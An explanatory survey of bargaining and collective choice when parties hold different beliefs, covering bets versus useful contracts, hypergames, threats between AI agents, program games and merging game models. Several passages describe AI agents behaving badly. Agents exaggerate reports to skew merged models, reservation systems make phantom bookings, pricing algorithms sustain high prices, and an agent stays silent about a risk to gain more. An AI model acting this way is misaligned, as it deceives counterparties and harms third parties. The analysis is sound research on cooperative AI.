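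Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, uses the term *spurious unanimity* for cases where people agree on what they prefer but have conflicting reasons. In Mongin's example, a proposed bridge would connect a poor, traditional country to a rich, modern neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect it to end their traditional way of life. The rest want it because they expect it to add a little convenience and leave that way of life alone.

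Mongin argues that an international body with money for bridges should give this agreement no weight. A preference is not in itself a reason for the body to act, so it has to consider the people's reasons, which conflict. The bridge may still be a good idea, but the agreement is not evidence that it is. Agreement on a voting rule can have the same problem. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes supporters and opponents of an amendment who all welcome a two-thirds rule because each camp believes that more than two thirds of voters are on its side.

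An impossibility theorem also supports the objection. Suppose an outside observer must have one set of probabilities and one utility function, and must adopt every strict preference that the parties share. If the parties differ enough in both beliefs and tastes, the observer has to copy one party's probabilities or one party's utilities. The agent in Critch's theorem avoids this because it evaluates each principal's utility using that principal's beliefs, and has no estimate of its own for the chance of red that it applies to both.

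Yildiz's theorem is about when optimists will settle. Mongin asks whether anyone else should take their agreement as a sign that the deal is good. Alice and Bob's bet is in their acceptable set whatever the answer. Mongin's objection matters to a mediator deciding which deals to recommend, or to a regulator that can forbid them. It also gives each party a reason to wonder why the other is so keen.

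### Telling a bet from a useful deal

Some deals between people with different beliefs would make sense even if their beliefs were the same. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes a test for such deals. In its example of a bet, Ann and Bill have a dollar each and care only about their average winnings. Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year's time, and Bill thinks the chance is 1/3. They agree that Ann takes both dollars if it does and Bill takes both if it doesn't. Each values the bet at $1.33.

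Mathematically, this trade is the same as a fruit swap between someone who prefers apples and someone who prefers bananas. Gilboa and colleagues argue that the cases differ because tastes can't be mistaken, whereas at least one of Ann and Bill must be wrong about oil.

One arrangement *no-betting Pareto dominates* another if everyone it affects prefers it by their own beliefs, and if they would also all prefer it under some single belief, which none of them has to hold. Ann and Bill's bet fails because Ann gains only if the chance of expensive oil is above one half, and Bill gains only if it is below. The cake bet fails too, since Alice needs the chance of red to be above two thirds and Bob needs it to be below one third. So a policy that is Pareto-optimal by Critch's theorem can fail the no-betting test.

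The contract for the mountain pass succeeds because both sides would still gain if they agreed that the chance of snow was one in ten. The shipper would make $5 and the grower would save $9. Gilboa and colleagues give a similar example in which an inventor offers an investor half the profits of a start-up in return for $1 million. The inventor thinks the company has a 90 per cent chance of success and the investor thinks it has 30 per cent, but both would gain if they agreed on any chance above about 18 per cent.

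The criterion is slightly similar to the common-model route because it depends on whether a common model *could* support the deal, but the parties do not have to build one. An outsider can often apply it without knowing the parties' exact beliefs, since their willingness to sign shows that each expects to gain.

Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, suggest a stricter criterion, *unanimity Pareto dominance*, which requires that every party gain by every party's beliefs. The rationale is that people should deal in good faith. If Ann bets with Bill because she trusts her own forecast, she must think that he is making a mistake and that she is profiting from it.

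In one example, a founder, Ada, would have to work sixteen-hour days for three years on her start-up. She thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of success, and at those odds both she and her investor, Babbage, would want to go ahead. Babbage thinks the chance is 30 per cent. He would still invest at those odds, but he would advise a daughter of his against founding the start-up. The deal passes the no-betting test but fails the stricter one.

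The contract for the mountain pass also fails the stricter test. By the shipper's estimate, the grower will pay an average of $95 for a service worth $80. A shipper who followed this standard would have to turn away a willing customer because of a forecast the customer has heard and rejected. That seems too much to ask of two firms, though it may be reasonable for an adviser whose client trusts their judgement.

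### Can a regulator forbid bets consistently?

Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, set three conditions for a regulator who wants to forbid harmful bets. The regulator should allow any trade that benefits everyone involved by their own beliefs, if those beliefs are the same. If the regulator allows several such trades in separate groups, it should also allow them at the same time. And if it allows two unrelated trades together, it should allow either one alone. They prove that the only policy that meets all three conditions is to allow every trade the parties want.

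Ann and Bill's bet shows how the proof works. Add Cai, who has the same beliefs as Ann but will have $2 if oil is expensive and only 10 cents if it is cheap. Cai wants insurance, so Cai pays Ann a dollar if oil is expensive and Ann pays Cai a dollar if it is cheap. Djal has the same beliefs as Bill and the opposite problem to Cai, so Djal makes the opposite trade with Bill. The regulator has to allow each trade, and has to allow them together. Everyone would have the same gains and losses if Ann bet with Bill while Cai and Djal insured each other, so the regulator has to allow that combination too. By the third condition, it then has to allow Ann and Bill's bet alone.

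The no-betting criterion violates the second condition. No single belief would make both Ann and Bill want their trades, even when they trade only with Cai and Djal. Crès and Tvede admit that violating the condition has some merit. They imagine two people who are each deciding whether to take a pill. One choice will save whoever makes it and the other will kill them, and the two people disagree about which is which. A regulator who hears from only one of them has no grounds to object, but after hearing from both, the regulator knows that one is about to die.

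They answer that people live with contradictions like this all the time, as religious believers and unbelievers do, and that a regulator who could step in for this reason could step in almost anywhere. Judging each trade separately would not help either, because Ann and Bill could then reach the forbidden result by finding partners like Cai and Djal. Bets are therefore hard to forbid without also restricting insurance, though this does not make the bet good for Ann and Bill.

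Crès and Tvede also summarise an objection by Duffie, who sees no basis for treating beliefs and tastes differently, since both are part of a person's preferences. It can also be impossible to tell from someone's behaviour which of the two explains it. Someone who wants to be paid when oil is expensive may think high oil prices are likely, or may just need the money more when prices are high. Gilboa and colleagues reply that people do treat beliefs and tastes differently. They consult experts about probabilities and change their minds when they see evidence, but they don't ask experts whether to like a food such as bananas.

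### Parties who are unsure of the odds

The examples so far give each party an exact probability. *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) lets each party have a range of probabilities that it finds plausible. A party then definitely prefers one option to another only if the first is better at every probability in its range. Suppose the French government puts the chance of severe warming under some climate policy at 10 to 50 per cent, and the British government puts it at 40 to 60 per cent. If a European decision-maker wants to respect every definite preference that the two governments share, and to give weight to both, it can use only the probabilities that both find plausible, from 40 to 50 per cent.

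If the parties' probability ranges overlap, any deal they both definitely prefer also passes the no-betting test, because both gain from it at any probability the ranges share. A party that admits it is unsure accepts fewer bets, and the deals it does accept are easier to defend.

If the ranges don't overlap, the decision-maker has to ignore one of the parties. Danan and colleagues therefore offer a weaker rule, under which the decision-maker follows unanimous preferences only where the parties have the same tastes about the possible outcomes. The decision-maker may then use any weighted average of the parties' probabilities, which in the example is any figure from 10 to 60 per cent.

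Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, consider people who withhold judgement. It seems natural that society shouldn't call the status quo at least as good as a reform if nobody is prepared to say so, but this principle can also follow a spurious agreement, even among people with identical ranges of probabilities. Suppose two politicians, Ann and Bob, both think the chance of some event is between 20 and 80 per cent. The reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob if the event happens, and the reverse if it doesn't. The status quo is worth zero to both. Ann won't say the status quo is at least as good, because she would expect to gain 10 from the reform if the chance were 80 per cent. Bob won't either, because he would expect to gain 10 if it were 20 per cent. Yet whether or not the event happens, the reform leaves them worse off by an average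 of 20 each.

Kurata and Nakamura prove that when tastes vary enough, this principle generally leaves only one person's tastes to decide the matter, unless everyone shares a single exact probability. They recommend applying the principle only where people want the same things. Society must then keep every combination of the probabilities that its members find plausible.

Suppose Ann and Bob would each gain 30 from the reform if the event happens and lose 70 if it doesn't, so the reform is worthwhile only if the event is at least 70 per cent likely. Ann's range is 60 to 80 per cent and Bob's is 20 to 30. Under the weaker rule from Danan and colleagues, society could settle on 80 per cent and endorse the reform, although neither Ann nor Bob would. Kurata and Nakamura's rule prevents this because society must also consider some average of Ann's 60 and Bob's 30, and any such average is below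 70.

*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) also finds that it is hard to respect every unanimous preference without ignoring someone, even if society's preferences can adapt flexibly to people's beliefs. These theorems are about forming one view for a whole society, so two parties can still sign a contract that each accepts by its own view. But the theorems suggest that a mediator will seldom find a neutral set of beliefs by which to judge the contract.

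### What the parties must still share

Critch's theorem applies only if the principals know one another's beliefs and have still decided not to change their own. An example from Mongin shows why this matters. An urn holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Both draw white. Each assumes that the other probably drew black, so each says that the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Anyone who hears both answers, including the two people themselves, can work out that both drew white and that the number is even.

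*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises the same objection, that rules that follow unanimous preferences can require a choice everyone would reject after pooling what they know. Parties should therefore exchange information before they bet on their differences. Critch suggests that a principal might even give up some weight in return for what the other principal knows.

The principals must also agree on which actions the agent can take, what it can observe and how many steps it has. They can have entirely different explanations of what produces the observations, as the grower and the shipper do with their sealed logger, as long as both can say how likely each reading is. If they also describe the readings differently, someone has to translate between their descriptions first.

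Principals who share a list of observations may still give some of them zero probability. If one principal gives an observation zero probability and it happens, that principal loses all its weight, as in the slippery run on FrozenLake. If both gave it zero probability, both weights are zero and every action satisfies the formula equally well, so the theorem places no limit on what the agent does next.

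## When the parties misjudge the game, each other or themselves

The principals in Critch's theorem know each other's beliefs, and the optimists in Yildiz's model know how long the other side will hold out. Real parties have to guess these things, and a wrong guess can prevent a deal that both would have accepted, even if both reason correctly.

### Two companies that both want peace

*Hypergame Analysis in E–Commerce* (Leclerc and Chaib-draa, 2002) describes two companies, P and Q, that each decide whether to cooperate or to attack the other's market. Each company likes peaceful coexistence best, followed by attacking a rival that doesn't fight back, then mutual attack, and finally being attacked without fighting back. But each wrongly believes that the other would most like to attack unopposed. The table shows the game as P perceives it. P's numbers come first, and higher numbers are better.

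| | Q cooperates | Q attacks |
|---|---|---|
| P cooperates | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| P attacks | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In this game, Q does better by attacking, whatever P does. P therefore expects an attack, and its best reply is to attack too, which gets it 2 instead of 1. Q perceives the mirror image of this game, so it reasons the same way. Both attack and get 2 each, when cooperation would have given them 4 each.

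Bennett introduced the *hypergame* in 1977 as the set of all the parties' perceived games. Leclerc and Chaib-draa argue that the companies would have cooperated if they had known each other's real preferences. That is slightly too strong, because mutual attack would then be stable as well as mutual cooperation. Cooperation would be stable because neither company wants to attack a peaceful rival.

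If only one company corrects its mistake, it can end up worse off. Suppose P learns what Q really wants and expects Q to have learned the same about P, but Q still distrusts P. Then P cooperates, Q attacks, and P gets its worst outcome. To prevent this, *Hypergame Analysis in Multiagent Environments* (Chaib-draa, 2001) suggests that an agent should accept a third party's correction only if the third party also assures it that the other side now sees the agent correctly. This rule works only if everyone is sincere.

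An enforceable contract would help even if the companies kept misjudging the game and thinking the worst of each other. Each prefers mutual cooperation to mutual attack even in the game it believes it is playing, so both would sign an agreement to cooperate.

Sometimes nobody proposes a deal that both parties would prefer, because each misjudges what the other wants. *Modeling Systems of Holding Back as Hypergames* (Sasaki, Hämäläinen and Saarinen, 2015) describes a long-married Finnish couple who would both like a more romantic life together. Each believes that the other is happiest with things as they are. On a scale from 1 to 4, their reserved life is worth 2 to each of them, but each thinks it is worth 4 to the other. Suggesting a change would feel like asking the other for a sacrifice, so neither suggests one.

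The couple's mistake is also hard to notice, because each sees exactly the behaviour they expected. If the husband bought roses anyway, he would risk a rejection, which he rates at 1. But his wife would see something she couldn't explain with her picture of him, and she might revise it.

### Pictures of pictures

The two companies are in a *first-level* hypergame, in which no party suspects that anyone sees the situation differently. In a *second-level* hypergame, at least one party also has a picture of how another sees the game. Suppose P knows what Q really wants and that Q expects an attack. P foresees that Q will attack, so it attacks too. Understanding Q better lets P avoid its worst outcome but doesn't bring peace. A third level adds what P thinks Q believes about P's game. Trencsenyi and colleagues stop there in their survey, partly because people seldom reason further.

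A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which no party could do better by changing only its own choice. The survey defines a *hypergame Nash equilibrium* as a combination that is a Nash equilibrium in every party's perceived game, as mutual attack is for the companies. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (Trencsenyi, 2025) adds a weaker version, in which each party's choice need only belong to some equilibrium of its own perceived game. The combined choices need not form an equilibrium in any of those games, so the weaker version also covers collisions that nobody expected.

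Trencsenyi's software works backwards from an outcome to the games the players could have believed they were playing that would make the outcome sensible. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player always gains by betraying the other, but the software can attribute cooperation to the players caring about each other's results. It returns every set of beliefs that meets its conditions, so it may not be possible to tell from the outcome alone who misunderstood what.

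An agent may also be unsure which picture of its opponent is right. The *hypergame normal form*, a later version of the theory, lets it weigh several. In the survey's rock-paper-scissors example, a player thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the opponent never uses scissors. Otherwise the opponent chooses almost or entirely at random. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, the survey's figures give paper an average score of about 0.25. The player can allow for being wrong by choosing a number g between 0 and 1, its "fear of being outguessed", and valuing each plan at

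$$(1-g)\times\text{expected score} + g\times\text{worst score}$$

Playing paper scores −1 at worst, so it is worth 0.25(1 − g) − g. Choosing at random with equal odds scores 0 on average against any opponent, so the player should stop trying to exploit the opponent's supposed blind spot if g is above about 0.2.

Most applications of hypergames to software agents aim to exploit such blind spots. For their survey, Trencsenyi and colleagues started with 320 search results and found 44 papers whose models could guide an agent's own decisions. Cybersecurity is the most active field, and many of its papers study how a defender can mislead an attacker, for instance with decoy computers. Half of the 44 papers are purely theoretical. The survey therefore offers more evidence that hypergames can describe misunderstandings, or help one side exploit them, than that they help both sides reach a deal.

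### Options that a party has never thought of

The companies and the couple know what the choices are and are wrong only about each other's preferences. The shipper's agent in the fruit negotiation, however, has never heard of the juice plant, a problem economists call *unawareness*. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, among others, have developed a theory of games with unawareness, which Sasaki and colleagues regard as essentially equivalent to hypergame theory.

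Being unaware of an event differs from thinking it impossible. If an agent gives an event zero probability, the event is still in its model, and a mediator can ask about it. An unaware agent would learn of the event from the question. For example, nobody can find out what such an agent would pay for protection against a port closure without telling it that ports can close.

A better-informed party therefore has to decide whether to share what it knows. In one of Leclerc and Chaib-draa's examples, P gains by hiding an option of its own that Q has never considered. The payoffs are 3 for P and 2 for Q if P ignores the option, but 6 and 0 if P uses it without telling Q. In another example, P gains by telling Q about an option that Q could use, which raises the payoffs from 3 and 2 to 4 and 3.

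The same choice affects what goes into a contract. Suppose a load of fruit is worth $400 to the grower if it arrives fresh, and the trip costs the shipper $300. Only the shipper knows of a 10 per cent chance that the port will close, which would spoil the load. Cold storage would prevent the spoilage for $10. The trip produces a total gain of $90 with storage and an average gain of $60 without it.

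A grower who is unaware of the danger will pay $380 in advance for a contract that doesn't mention it. The shipper then makes $80, and the grower loses $20 on average. If the shipper mentions the danger and they split the $90 gain equally, the shipper makes $45. So the shipper has a reason to stay silent, even though silence reduces their combined gain by $30.

The contract without storage is in the acceptable set because the grower prefers it under their own model. A grower who doesn't know that ports can close, but suspects there are dangers nobody has mentioned, can still ask for a general clause, such as a refund if the fruit arrives above a certain temperature for any reason.

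### A threat that misfires

Parties may know all the options and each other's aims but still misjudge each other's beliefs. Suppose one agent threatens to harm another unless it hands something over. The target would lose 20 by giving in and 100 if the threat were carried out. It doesn't know whether the threatener has bound itself to act, but it puts the chance at p. It expects to lose 100p by refusing, so it gives in only if p is above 0.2.

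A threatener that can bind itself will do so only if it expects the target to give in. Suppose it thinks the target puts p at 0.3, but the target puts it at 0.1. The threatener makes the threat, the target refuses, and the threatener carries it out, which is the worst result for both. This could not have happened if both had used the same figure and known that they did, because the target would have given in at 0.3 and the threatener would not have made the threat at 0.1.

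Both estimates can be reasonable, since agents often have little evidence about one another's commitments. Researchers who study conflict between AI systems call this the *prior selection problem*. Different developers would need to give their agents matching priors, or at least a common method of forming estimates in the most dangerous encounters. The agents can't just average their reported estimates, because the target would gain by understating how seriously it takes the threat. One suggestion is to agree in advance on how to score estimates against evidence both agents have seen, then use the one that scores best. Clifton's collaborative game specification extends the idea from priors to the whole description of the game.

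Agents can clash even if they agree about the facts. Two developers might both train their agents to be fair, but one developer's agents may take turns at getting their way while the other's equalise everyone's gains. Agents from the same developer do well together, but the two groups may clash when they meet. This is an *equilibrium selection problem*, because each way of being fair is stable if everybody follows it. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (stefan.torges, 2021) argues that aligning AI systems is not enough to prevent disastrous bargaining failures between them, and this problem helps to explain why.

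### Modelling the modeller

A complete model of agent B includes B's model of agent A, which includes A's model of B, and so on. One could conclude that two agents can never both have exact beliefs about each other, since each would then need exact beliefs about itself.

This claim is too strong, because game theorists can avoid the regress. They list possible worlds, each specifying the facts and what every agent remembers, and each agent assigns a probability to every world on the list. The list and the probabilities then determine what A thinks B believes, to any depth, without either agent having to contain a copy of the other.

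With a common prior, the layers of belief largely reduce to one. Without a common prior, the beliefs are still well defined, but any layer can matter. The threat misfired because of a mistake in the second layer, about what the target believed. In either case, the agents need the same list of worlds, or lists that they can combine. The shipper's agent has no world with a juice plant in it, so it can't represent what the grower's agent is thinking. An agent can therefore model another's probabilities while keeping its own, but only if its ontology includes what the other is thinking about.

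### Programs that read each other

People have to guess how the other party would respond, but programs that can read each other's source code can sometimes check, and choose accordingly. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program can cooperate with exact copies of itself and betray every other program. If two principals both submit this program, the copies cooperate, and neither principal can gain by switching to a different program.

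Such programs can still fail to agree when there are several good deals to choose from. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants choosing a time for their principals to meet. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the principals don't meet and each gets 0.

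A stubborn program always picks its own principal's favourite slot. A flexible one does the same unless it detects that the other program is stubborn, in which case it picks the other principal's favourite. Against a flexible program, a stubborn one gets 3 and another flexible one gets 0, because two flexible programs each pick their own principal's favourite. Against a stubborn program, a stubborn one gets 0 and a flexible one gets 1. If these are the only programs, the stubborn one is the better choice whenever the other program is more than 25 per cent likely to be flexible. If both principals believe the other's program is that likely to be flexible, both submit stubborn programs and they never meet.

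DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* argues that even very capable AIs may make incompatible demands in this way. It considers the kind of bargaining described in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a simplified model from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies AI conflict. In this model, the agents can make fully credible commitments that depend on each other's programs, and they have no private information about matters such as their strength, but they don't know which program the other will choose.

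Suppose the agents are Alice and Bob. Bob could avoid a clash by looking at Alice's program before he chooses his own. But Alice may write her program to demand more from anyone who looks, because someone who looks first probably intends to adapt to what he finds. Looking therefore makes Bob safer but may get him a worse deal. Say he can look and get 40 out of 100, or demand 60 without looking. If a clash would leave him with 0, he does better by not looking when he is more than two-thirds sure that Alice's demand will be compatible with his. If a clash would leave him with −50, he has to be about 82 per cent sure.

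Bob could also choose without looking but have his program lower its demand if the two demands clash. Alice can prepare for this too, by writing a program that demands more from any program that backs down. If Bob expects that, he may prefer a program that never backs down.

Finally, Alice and Bob might reason so similarly that each can treat its own choice as a sign of what the other will choose. Sharing a *decision theory*, a set of principles for making choices, isn't enough for that, because they may still describe the problem differently, notice different evidence or use different shortcuts. Even if they reason identically, they may have seen different things.

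DiGiovanni claims only that none of these methods rules out clashes, not that clashes are inevitable or rational, and does not estimate how often capable agents would clash. The argument also depends on Alice being able to detect whether Bob has looked at her program. If he could look in secret, she could not penalise him for it, and looking first would work.

A 1993 theorem by Kalai and Lehrer, which DiGiovanni considers as an objection, supports the idea that rational agents learn to predict each other when they repeat the same game indefinitely. It assumes that the players update their beliefs by Bayes's rule and always do what seems best given those beliefs. If each also starts by giving some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is really using, their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium in the long run.

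That condition is harder to meet when the strategy can be any program, and a single high-stakes negotiation gives the players no long run to learn in. DiGiovanni replies that Alice can study Bob's past decisions, but it isn't clear what she should infer from them about his choice now. Bob made those decisions with other beliefs about other agents, and perhaps with less at stake or with stronger institutions to restrain everyone.

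Another objection is that rational agents can predict each other by examining their own reasoning. DiGiovanni thinks it more likely that rational agents fall into several clusters and that this method works only within a cluster. A third objection is that people in practice play as equilibrium theory predicts. DiGiovanni answers that they often don't, even in games far simpler than a contest between programs.

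### Making a clash less costly

Parties that can't rule out a clash may still be able to limit the damage. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they began with. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) explains the idea with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country lets a representative decide whether to send an army to demand the desert or only defend its own borders.

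| | Country 2 demands | Country 2 holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Country 1 holds back | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. Suppose the two governments instead tell their representatives to raise no armies, to make any demand by sending only the country's leader, and to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as a war. The representatives then face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. But if both demand the desert, no war follows, and the real result is worth 1 to each country instead of −3. Each government's instructions apply only if the other gives the same ones, since an unarmed country would otherwise be open to invasion.

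The governments don't need to know how often their representatives would have clashed. If each representative would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, war would have broken out one time in sixteen. The new instructions would then raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

The guarantee assumes that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, even with these assumptions, deciding whether a game has a safe improvement is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that works for every game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study other kinds of commitment, including some that depend on how the players would have played by default. They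 find fast methods for some cases and prove that others are hard.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two further forms. An agent with a *surrogate goal* builds its successor to care slightly more about some new goal than about the agent's real one. Anyone who wants to threaten the successor will then target the new goal, so the real one is safe even if the threat is carried out. With *simulated conflict*, the parties bargain as usual, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. They don't have to agree on what would be fair or change their demands.

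Everyone gains if all the parties adopt such a change, but each must also want to. DiGiovanni and colleagues study programs that can *renegotiate*. Each program works out what would happen if both followed their original plans. If the plans clash and both programs accept the same better outcome, they switch to it. The two stubborn assistants could renegotiate to slot 3 and each get 1 instead of 0.

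Renegotiating differs from backing down because the program can refuse to switch if the other side has raised its demands in response. Alice would then gain nothing by bargaining harder against it. Under certain assumptions about the parties' beliefs, each party is willing to use a program that guarantees everyone at least a minimum payoff. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, summarise this minimum as what a player would get from its least preferred trade, which is 1 for each assistant. The method can't guarantee more, because a party confident of getting its favourite outcome may refuse anything less.

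The main assumption is that nobody punishes a party for being willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where the researchers developed the result, lists several doubts about it. An opponent might demand more merely because it notices that a party uses safe improvements. The published program also offers its fallback too freely, which invites exploitation. Each party must also be able to verify what the other would have done in situations that never arose.

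A safety net can also encourage risk-taking. A party that would have demanded 50 per cent may ask for 60 if it knows that a clash will do little harm. If the other side expects this, it may refuse to take part.

### Overrating oneself

Parties can also be wrong about their own position. In the fruit negotiation, the grower's agent values no deal at 3, so it would accept Z, which is worth 5. Suppose it overestimates what the juice plant will pay and values no deal at 5.5. It then refuses W and Z and would accept only Y, which the shipper's agent rejects. The acceptable set is empty, although both sides would have gained from Z. If the agent makes the opposite mistake and values no deal at 1, it may accept X and get 2 when it could have had 3 by walking away. A mediator who asks only for yes-or-no answers can't detect either mistake, because the agents answer honestly.

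An agent's estimate of its alternatives may also become wrong when the agent acts on it. If every grower's agent turns to the juice plant because of last year's prices, this year's price will fall. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that developers build this error into AI systems by training them as if the world would not react to them. They imagine reservation systems that make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and people go without dinner while tables in fully booked restaurants stand empty. The paper also cites real cases, such as pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high by adapting to one another.

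Political scientists study overconfidence as a possible cause of war. Suppose two countries dispute land worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both think the odds are even, each expects 40 from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gives each side more than 40. But if one country thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning and the other thinks it has a 60 per cent chance, they expect 60 and 50 from a war. These add up to 110, so no split can satisfy both, just as no settlement can satisfy two litigants whose optimism is too great for the legal costs they would save.

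Countries could try to correct such errors by telling each other what they know. But in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon points out that they have a reason to exaggerate their strength or their willingness to fight, so the other side can't simply believe them. A country may then risk war even if it doesn't overrate itself. Suppose it knows that its rival would accept 30 if weak but would need 50 if strong, and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the rival is strong. Offering 50 avoids war and leaves it with 50. Offering 30 leaves it with 70 if the rival is weak but leads to war if the rival is strong. With the same costs of war as before, that war is worth 30 to it, so offering 30 is worth 54 on average, which is more than the 50 it would keep by offering 50.

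Scholars disagree about whether optimism on both sides can start a war between fully rational countries. If the countries have a common prior, each should treat the other's readiness to fight as a sign that the other has good news of its own, and become less confident. The logic of the no-trade theorem then implies that they could not both knowingly choose war over a settlement. But a war doesn't need both sides' consent, because one country can attack, or make an offer that is too low, before it finds out how confident the other is. And if the countries have different priors, as Lipman's owner and buyer do, each can stay optimistic even when it knows that the other is optimistic too.

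Simulated conflict could help the two overconfident countries, although no division of the land can. If both trust the simulation to have the same winner as a real war, one expects 70 from it and the other expects 60, which is 10 more than each expects from fighting. Like Alice and Bob with their cake, the countries would be betting on their disagreement. But both would first have to accept the simulation as a faithful copy of the war, which means agreeing about weapons, terrain and tactics while still disagreeing about who would win.

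## Building a common model first: methods, simulations and costs

Before two countries can settle a dispute by simulated war, they have to agree on how the simulation works. Parties who build a common model first agree in the same way on a description of the whole negotiation. They can then search that description together for new deals and use methods that start from one game both sides accept, such as Nash's rule and, in Clifton's view, safe Pareto improvements.

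### Merging two private models

Clifton's *collaborative game specification* sets out this route step by step. It is meant for agents that face the prior selection problem.

1. Each agent reports its private model of the game, which it may distort in its own favour.
2. Each compares the other's report with its own and refuses to go on if the two are too far apart.
3. If neither refuses, they merge the reports, for example by averaging the payoffs.
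4. They solve the merged game by a rule that both accept, such as choosing the stable outcome with the highest total payoff.
5. Each plays its part in that solution. After a refusal, each acts on its own model instead.

Clifton illustrates this with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each either swerves or drives on. Each would most like the other to swerve, and if neither does, they crash. In each of the two stable outcomes, exactly one driver swerves. In "noisy Chicken", each agent sees the payoffs with a random error, as two companies might if they estimated them separately from data. By default, each agent picks the stable outcome with the higher total payoff in the game it sees. Although both follow this same principle, they can pick different outcomes because they see different payoffs. The error alone decides which outcome each agent picks, so each is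 equally likely to swerve or drive on, and they crash a quarter of the time.

If the agents average their reports, they both use the same game and choose the same outcome, so they can't crash. But averaging gives each of them a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the shipper's fee will depend on the average of two estimates of the fuel cost. The shipper's agent expects $50 and the grower's agent expects $46, so the average is $48. The shipper's agent could raise it to $58 by reporting $70. The grower's agent could lower it by reporting less than $46, and if nothing restrained them, the average would soon have little relation to the actual fuel cost.

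Refusals limit this exaggeration. If the grower's agent rejects any figure more than $10 from its own, each extra dollar of exaggeration makes a refusal more likely, and the shipper's agent can't tell how much is safe because it doesn't know the grower's figure. Honest estimates will sometimes differ by more than $10 too. But an agent that never refused would encourage lying, so Clifton accepts that agents will sometimes fail to agree on a common model even when both are honest.

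In Clifton's simulation, AI developers choose whether their agents distort their reports by zero, one third, two thirds or all of σ. Clifton set σ, which measures the size of the random errors, at 0.5. The agents merge their reports if these differ by less than 8σ, a cutoff Clifton found by trial and error. After 1,000 runs, there was exactly one pair of distortions where neither developer would want to change only their own.

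The cutoff is so loose that, if the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, two agents that both distort as much as they can will refuse to merge only about once in 90,000 meetings. The cap on distortion is what restrains the agents in this simulation, so the simulation is a weak test of whether refusals would restrain an agent that could report anything. Agents would need fewer refusals if they could check each other's reports. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest that computer agents might overcome problems of private information by becoming more transparent to each other.

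### A compromise that neither side believes

Averaging can also produce a deal that one party would reject. In the fruit negotiation, suppose contract X is worth 6 to the grower if there is no frost and 1 if there is. The grower's agent thinks frost is 80 per cent likely, so it values X at 2. The shipper's agent is sure there will be no frost, so it thinks X is worth 6 to the grower. The average of the two values is 4. With the other numbers unchanged, X's Nash product is (4 − 3) × (7 − 2) = 5 and Z's is 4, so Nash's rule selects X in the merged game. But the grower's agent still thinks frost is 80 per cent likely, so it expects 2 from X and would rather walk away with 3.

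The grower might still accept the procedure in advance, because averaged forecasts could turn out better than its own over hundreds of negotiations. Clifton's developers likewise judge the method by its average results over many games. With a single contract, though, the grower's agent has good reason to back out once it sees the answer.

The first danger Clifton lists is that the agents may specify a game in which fighting is rational, for example because one side is hiding its strength or can't promise not to strike first. The model may also be wrong. For example, nuclear powers that underestimate the chance of a false alarm may put their weapons on sensitive triggers, believing nobody will ever launch them.

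Training an agent to write down a model and a utility function, and then to maximise that function, may also lead it to do the same outside negotiations, where its developers wanted more limited behaviour. Developers still have to coordinate on a prior and on a way of choosing between equilibria, so the method shifts part of the selection problem from the agents to their developers.

The method also needs models to merge, and most AI agents have no payoff table to report. Clifton suggests extracting a model from an agent's behaviour, then using a good simulator to find out which ways of reporting it leave the agent better off. To demonstrate the method for an AI system to imitate, people will have to write out games that may be extremely complicated.

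### The same model and different ideas of fairness

The drivers in noisy Chicken share a principle but have different models. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied the opposite case in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. Their agents all had a correct model of the game, including each other's rewards, but many still failed to cooperate. In one game, two people want to go to a concert together, either Bach (B) or Stravinsky (S).

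| | Second chooses B | Second chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| First chooses B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First chooses S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

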